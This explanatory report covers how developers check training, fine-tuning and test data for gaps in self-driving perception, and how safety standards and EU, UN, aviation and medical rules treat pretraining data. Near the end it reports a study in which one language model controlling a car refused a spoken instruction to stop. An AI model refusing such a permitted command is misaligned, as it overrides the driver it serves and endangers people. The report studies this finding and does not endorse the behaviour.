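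Developers can test for this by removing every foggy frame from the reference data, refitting the density model, and checking whether it flags the removed frames. If it misses most of them, its failure to flag fog in other data is little evidence that the reference data covers fog. Developers should repeat the test for each important condition, because a model that detects snow well may still miss rain.

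A second encoder with different training also helps, since it may not share the weakness. But even a good monitor produces many false alarms when the gap is rare. Suppose a new city's recordings contain 10,000 ordinary frames and 100 in dense fog. The thresholds in the study would flag about 500 of the ordinary frames by chance. DINOv2 with a mixture would also flag 27 of the foggy frames, while Grounding DINO with a flow would flag all 100. Even in the better case, annotators would have to review about 600 frames to find the 100 foggy ones.

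### Searching for rare images

If a team already suspects a gap, it can search its data for examples. Embacher and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, built SearchAD to measure how well this works. Over eight months, annotators inspected all 423,798 frames and drew more than 513,000 boxes around objects from 90 rare classes. They averaged over a minute per image, or at least 7,000 hours in total. The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation frames.

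In the benchmark, a model receives a written description or five example pictures and ranks all the test images by similarity. The main score, average precision, is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the relevant images. If a class has two relevant images, ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 75%.

The best model without further training, NARADIO, averaged 14.27% with written queries and 8.31% with example pictures. By a simpler measure, if the test set contains 100 images of a class, NARADIO's top 100 results include only about 18 of them on average. Fine-tuning another model, BLIP2, on SearchAD's labels raised its score with written queries from 9.14% to 12.06%.

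Averages conceal large differences between classes:

| Written query | OpenCLIP | BLIP2 | NARADIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 86.36% | 87.33% | 1.58% |
| Snow | 60.34% | 66.47% | 61.49% |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 0.82% | 1.64% | 16.56% |
| Walking frame with wheels | 0.26% | 0.40% | 10.85% |
| Wheelchair | 1.28% | 1.40% | 5.65% |

NARADIO compares the query with small parts of each image, which helps it find small objects but can cause errors about the whole scene. Embacher and colleagues found that it misidentified dirty windscreens as fog. OpenCLIP and BLIP2 are much better at finding fog but almost useless for finding wheelchairs. The best result for wheelchairs was 8.67%, from NARADIO with example pictures.

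Object size explains much of the difficulty. BLIP2 scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. When the researchers ran it on candidate regions of each image separately, as well as on the full image, its score with example pictures rose from 7.95% to 12.46%.

A search that finds no wheelchair users is weak evidence that a dataset lacks them. A search that does find them is more informative because annotators can confirm each image, which gives a minimum count and often enough pictures to start a test set. Most of the models in the benchmark learned from images and captions, so their scores do not measure how well a purely self-supervised encoder represents the same objects.

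### Finding groups with high error rates

With a labelled test set, a developer can also look for failures directly and work back to the missing data. Software groups the test images by their features and ranks the groups by miss rate. People then look at the worst groups and try to name what the images in each one share. They might find a group of cyclists in low sun, although nobody had listed low sun as an attribute.

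Searching many groups for high miss rates produces false discoveries. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in all conditions, and software divides the test set into 1,000 groups of 50 people. By chance, about three groups will have eight or more misses, a rate of at least 16%. Someone looking at the images in those groups may well find a plausible explanation for the misses. The team should therefore write down its description of the group, collect new images that fit it, and measure the miss rate again.

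The grouping has the same weaknesses as the encoder, so it may put wheelchair users in the same groups as people on foot. Grouping by the detector's errors and confidence scores as well as the features can help separate them. But no method can find a group the detector fails on if that group is missing from the test set.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and test data

A perception system depends on at least three datasets, and a gap has a different meaning in each.

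| Dataset | What a gap may lead to | Main difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The encoder represents the condition poorly | No labels, huge size, and often no access |
| Fine-tuning | The added layers don't learn to use what the encoder represents | Labels may lack the class, such as wheelchair user |
| Test | The failure stays hidden | Often comes from the same drives as the fine-tuning data |

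Comparing two datasets only with each other can miss gaps they share. If the fine-tuning and test frames come from the same drives, the test data may contain no combination that the fine-tuning data lacks. The difference measure is then zero, even though both sets may lack wheelchair users after dark. The team also has to compare each set with the operational design domain, and preferably with recordings from the place where the system will be used.

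The PASS experiment showed that plentiful labels in fine-tuning can make up for a gap in pretraining. Such a gap is more worrying when the fine-tuning set shares it or the encoder stays frozen. A gap in the test set is the most urgent to fill, because until the team fills it, they cannot tell whether gaps in the pretraining and fine-tuning sets have done any harm.

Teams that download an encoder often cannot inspect its pretraining data. They can still run a linear probe on a small labelled set for each important condition, but they cannot tell from a poor result whether the pretraining data lacked the condition or the training method discarded information about it.

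### An order for the checks

Cheap checks that need no encoder should come first, since they can correct the data on which the later ones depend.

1. **List the conditions.** Turn the operational design domain into attributes, and add any that crash reports or track tests suggest, such as reflective clothing. Mark the combinations where an error could kill someone, and require examples of these in full, not just as pairs.
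2. **Separate the drives.** Remove near-duplicates and make sure that no drive contributes to both the fine-tuning and the test set.
3. **Count encounters.** For each combination, count separate encounters instead of frames. Do this for each dataset, using searches and manual checks where labels are missing.
4. **Fill the test set.** Collect labelled examples of the dangerous combinations before deciding whether the training data needs more. Use the rule of three to work out how many each group needs.
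5. **Estimate the unseen.** Apply the Good–Turing estimate to scene types, counted by drive, and repeat it for every new operating area.
6. **Look for unlisted gaps.** Compare recordings from the place of use with the training data in the feature spaces of at least two encoders, after testing each with gaps created on purpose. When annotators find a new condition, add it to the list and count again.
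7. **Measure errors by group.** Calculate miss rates for the listed groups, search for others, and confirm any discovery on new images.
8. **Test the suspected cause.** If one group still has a high miss rate, add examples of it to the fine-tuning data first. To find out whether pretraining contributed, train encoders with and without the missing images and keep everything else the same.

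## What safety standards and law require of training data

Whether developers must carry out such checks depends on the standards and laws that apply to their product. Most of these documents cover training data in some way, but few mention pretraining, so it is often open to interpretation whether they apply to the unlabelled images used to pretrain an encoder.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

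ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in reflective workwear even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Abrecht and colleagues describe the chain of causes in the standard. A component has a weakness, called a functional insufficiency, which has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The component then produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. For example, an encoder may represent people wearing reflective strips poorly. When headlights hit the strips, the detector misses the person, and the car doesn't brake. The manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep monitoring the system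 on the road.

The Bosch engineers call the start of this chain a "safety concern". It is the source of the weakness, such as a lack of similar examples in training. Their scope includes self-supervised networks, so a gap in the pretraining data can be a safety concern, as can a gap in the labelled data. However, a manufacturer may be able to show that the risk is acceptable by testing the finished detector, without examining any pretraining images.

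### ISO/PAS 8800: a life cycle for datasets

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. Its chapter on data covers datasets from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. The document sets no figure for how complete a dataset must be. ISO explains in the introduction that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes.

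The document is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it does not exclude self-supervised pretraining. But its guidance on deriving detailed safety requirements is for supervised learning, as is the example safety argument in a 2024 draft from ISO. The draft covers transfer learning, which includes reusing a pretrained network for a new task, only in an informative annex. Such annexes give advice but impose no requirements.

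Downloaded encoders also do not fit the life cycle described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which starts with a safety argument and safety requirements, followed by data management. When a carmaker downloads an encoder, another company has already collected the images without knowing the carmaker's requirements. The carmaker can follow the life cycle for its own fine-tuning and test data, but it can check the pretraining data only after they are collected, if it has access to them.

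It is also hard to decide how much data is enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions but a person must take over on request. Without a target error rate, a team cannot work out how many test examples it needs.

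### ISO 34503 and UL 4600

ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A team can use these categories to list the attributes against which it measures coverage, but the standard doesn't determine how many examples of each condition a training set needs.

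UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including the data used to train and validate machine learning, but it sets no pass mark for a dataset. If a safety case ignores the pretraining data, an independent assessor could therefore object, and the developer would have to respond with evidence.

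### From a coverage figure to a safety argument

AMLAS, from the University of York, is one of several methods that help developers write the machine learning part of a safety case. Its users set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, then explain why the data meets them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS concentrates on development, so a team also needs a plan for monitoring the system in use.

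Before a team can claim that "pedestrians in reflective clothing are adequately covered", it has to define the terms. Based on the IIHS and ADAC tests, it could use four kinds of clothing (a vest, a jacket, workwear with strips on the limbs, and a child's reflective clothes) and three levels of street lighting (none, 10 lux and 20 lux), which makes 12 combinations. It also has to define "adequately" with a number, for example that the detector may miss at most 1% of these pedestrians at the car's stopping distance.

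A test set that contains all 12 combinations has 100% coverage, even if it has only 25 separate encounters of each, or 300 in total. If the detector misses none of the 300, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1% for this mix of encounters, but only that it is below about 11% for any one combination. To support the 1% target for each combination separately, the team would need about 300 encounters of each without a miss, or 3,600 in total.

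The full argument needs evidence about each dataset and about the car:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The test data covers the 12 combinations | About 300 separate encounters of each, from drives not used in fine-tuning | Reflective clothing that nobody listed |
| The detector finds these pedestrians | Miss rate for each combination | A test set with mostly nearby, fully visible people |
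| The fine-tuning data has enough examples | Counts of encounters, and retraining with some of them removed | Missing or incorrect labels |
| The encoder represents these pedestrians well | Linear probes for each combination, compared with a second encoder | Fine-tuning that changes the features |
| The car brakes in time | Track tests with dummies in the same clothing | Dummies that are easier to detect than people |
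| The claim remains true in use | Reports of near misses and late braking | A monitor that relies on the same detector |

Coverage of the test data makes the measured miss rates credible, but coverage of the training data is weaker evidence of how well a detector performs. The pedestrian audits showed that the number of training examples does not reliably predict performance, so 5,000 training frames of reflective clothing do not establish that a detector can handle it.

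The safety argument can cover pretraining even without a full record of the images. Abrecht and colleagues treat pretraining as a design decision that developers have to justify with qualitative and quantitative evidence about its possible negative effects. The linear probes in the table could be part of that evidence. The best average score on a public benchmark would not be enough to justify the decision.

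### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act contains detailed legal requirements for training data. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must also

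- keep track of where the data came from and how it was collected
- examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them
- identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them
- take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

The article does not mention pretraining, but the Act elsewhere defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. An encoder's weights are learnable parameters, so on a literal reading the definition includes the unlabelled images used to fit them.

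A provider could reply that the article allows several datasets to meet the requirements in combination. If the pretraining set has few night scenes, for example, the provider might argue that its fine-tuning set makes up for the shortage. The transfer experiments support this argument to some extent, at least when all layers are fine-tuned on plenty of suitable data. But the argument concerns only whether the data is representative. The provider would still have to track where the data came from, which may be impossible for an encoder downloaded without that information.

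Checking for bias can require sensitive personal data, such as a person's race or health. The AI Act previously gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extends that basis to providers of other AI systems and models. A company that only develops encoders could therefore use such data for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

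### Postponed dates and the position of cars

The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the 2028 date is for products in Section A of that annex.

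The Act as adopted in 2024 placed medical devices in Section A, and motor vehicles and aircraft in Section B. Article 10 does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, the EU has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces this wording for aviation. A carmaker seeking type approval, the official permission to sell a model, therefore does not have to meet Article 10 on either date, but it may have to meet similar requirements later if the EU adds them to vehicle law.

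The EU AI Act could treat a roadside camera differently from a camera in a car. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. If a city uses cameras to close a tunnel when a pedestrian is inside, the 2027 date could apply to that system, even though Article 10 does not directly cover a car's pedestrian detector with the same encoder.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude AI used only for convenience, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that stops a machine when a worker's hand comes too close would meet the definition, but one that checks bottles for scratches normally would not.

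### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It passed the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 185.

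Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month" after adoption. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The January date is better supported because it comes from a named person involved in the process.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and will have to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor its performance after sale. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced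 at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving, called the approach "technology neutral".

These summaries list no separate duty to document pretraining data, but an authority might still ask about this data when assessing a safety case. Guidance on suitable evidence was still in preparation in mid-2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the working group planned to discuss in September.

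### Aviation and medical devices

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a dataset complete if it covers the whole operating domain, and representative if its distribution resembles the one the system will meet. These two requirements can conflict. If 1% of a runway detector's landings are in fog, a representative set of 10,000 landings contains about 100 in fog. A set with 5,000 foggy landings would give the developer more evidence about a dangerous condition, but it would no longer match normal operation.

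EASA also asks applicants who reuse a trained model to check whether its original operating domain and intended behaviour fit the new use, and whether adequate documentation is available. An encoder pretrained on holiday photographs has no operating domain in the aviation sense, so an applicant would probably need substantial evidence from its own tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked more directly for the origin of pretraining data in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft recommended that manufacturers describe how well their data represents the intended patients and report performance for relevant subgroups. It also recommended that manufacturers who used a pretrained model name the dataset it was trained on and explain how they obtained the model. This would include a self-supervised encoder, since the recommendation is not limited to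 pretraining with labels. FDA guidance generally does not bind manufacturers, but it shows them what reviewers expect.

### Should developers have to document third-party pretraining data?

Regulators could accept a third-party encoder only if its developer discloses where the pretraining data came from. Alternatively, they could accept it without that disclosure if the finished system passes suitable tests.

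One argument for disclosure is that tests can be misleading if the encoder was trained on the test images. A hospital that tests a system on public X-rays cannot know whether an undocumented encoder was trained on them. If it was, the system may perform better in the test than on new patients. Private test images largely avoid this problem, but they may be expensive to collect.

Knowing where the pretraining data came from also helps developers decide what to test. Glocker and colleagues' chest X-ray audit examined an encoder whose pretraining images came mostly from India. A hospital elsewhere that knows this can test for differences among its own patients before it uses the encoder. A trustworthy record of the sources may also protect against data poisoning better than ordinary tests, which are unlikely to contain the trigger an attacker planted in the pretraining images.

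One argument for relying on tests is that a dataset's contents only weakly predict a detector's performance. A regulator who knew only that the PASS pretraining set had no people in it might have rejected encoders that turned out to work well for detecting people. Disclosure may also reveal very little. For example, knowing that DINOv3's developers drew on public Instagram posts isn't enough to work out how many of the images show road workers at night.

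If developers could not document every image used to train the self-supervised encoders in the pathology study by Vaidya and colleagues, a strict documentation rule might force hospitals to use smaller models with larger performance gaps between patient groups. Privacy, copyright and trade secrets also limit what developers can publish.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) shows what tests can reveal about language models without access to their training data. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, gave 30 spoken driving commands to a system that could run on any of four language models. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond, which is too slow for steering. The team also explains that carmakers could previously trace data from collection to testing, but have little control over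 how another company's model was trained. Choosing the right model and monitoring it in use therefore become more important.

European law gives only limited help to a company that wants this information. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. But suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

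Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ability to generate language, images or video is a sign that a model is general-purpose. DINOv3 produces only features, so it probably would not qualify. A vision-language model that answers questions about a road scene could qualify if it is large enough.

Of the guidance from 2025 and 2026, the FDA's draft most clearly favours disclosure, while the UN rules focus more on the finished vehicle and the manufacturer's processes. The experiments support testing more than disclosure as proof of safety, provided that developers report results for each relevant group and condition. But a short statement of the encoder's data sources, countries, collection dates and filters would take its developer little effort and help the buyer choose those tests. If the filters removed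 graphic images, for instance, a carmaker would know to test whether its detector recognises a person lying in the road.
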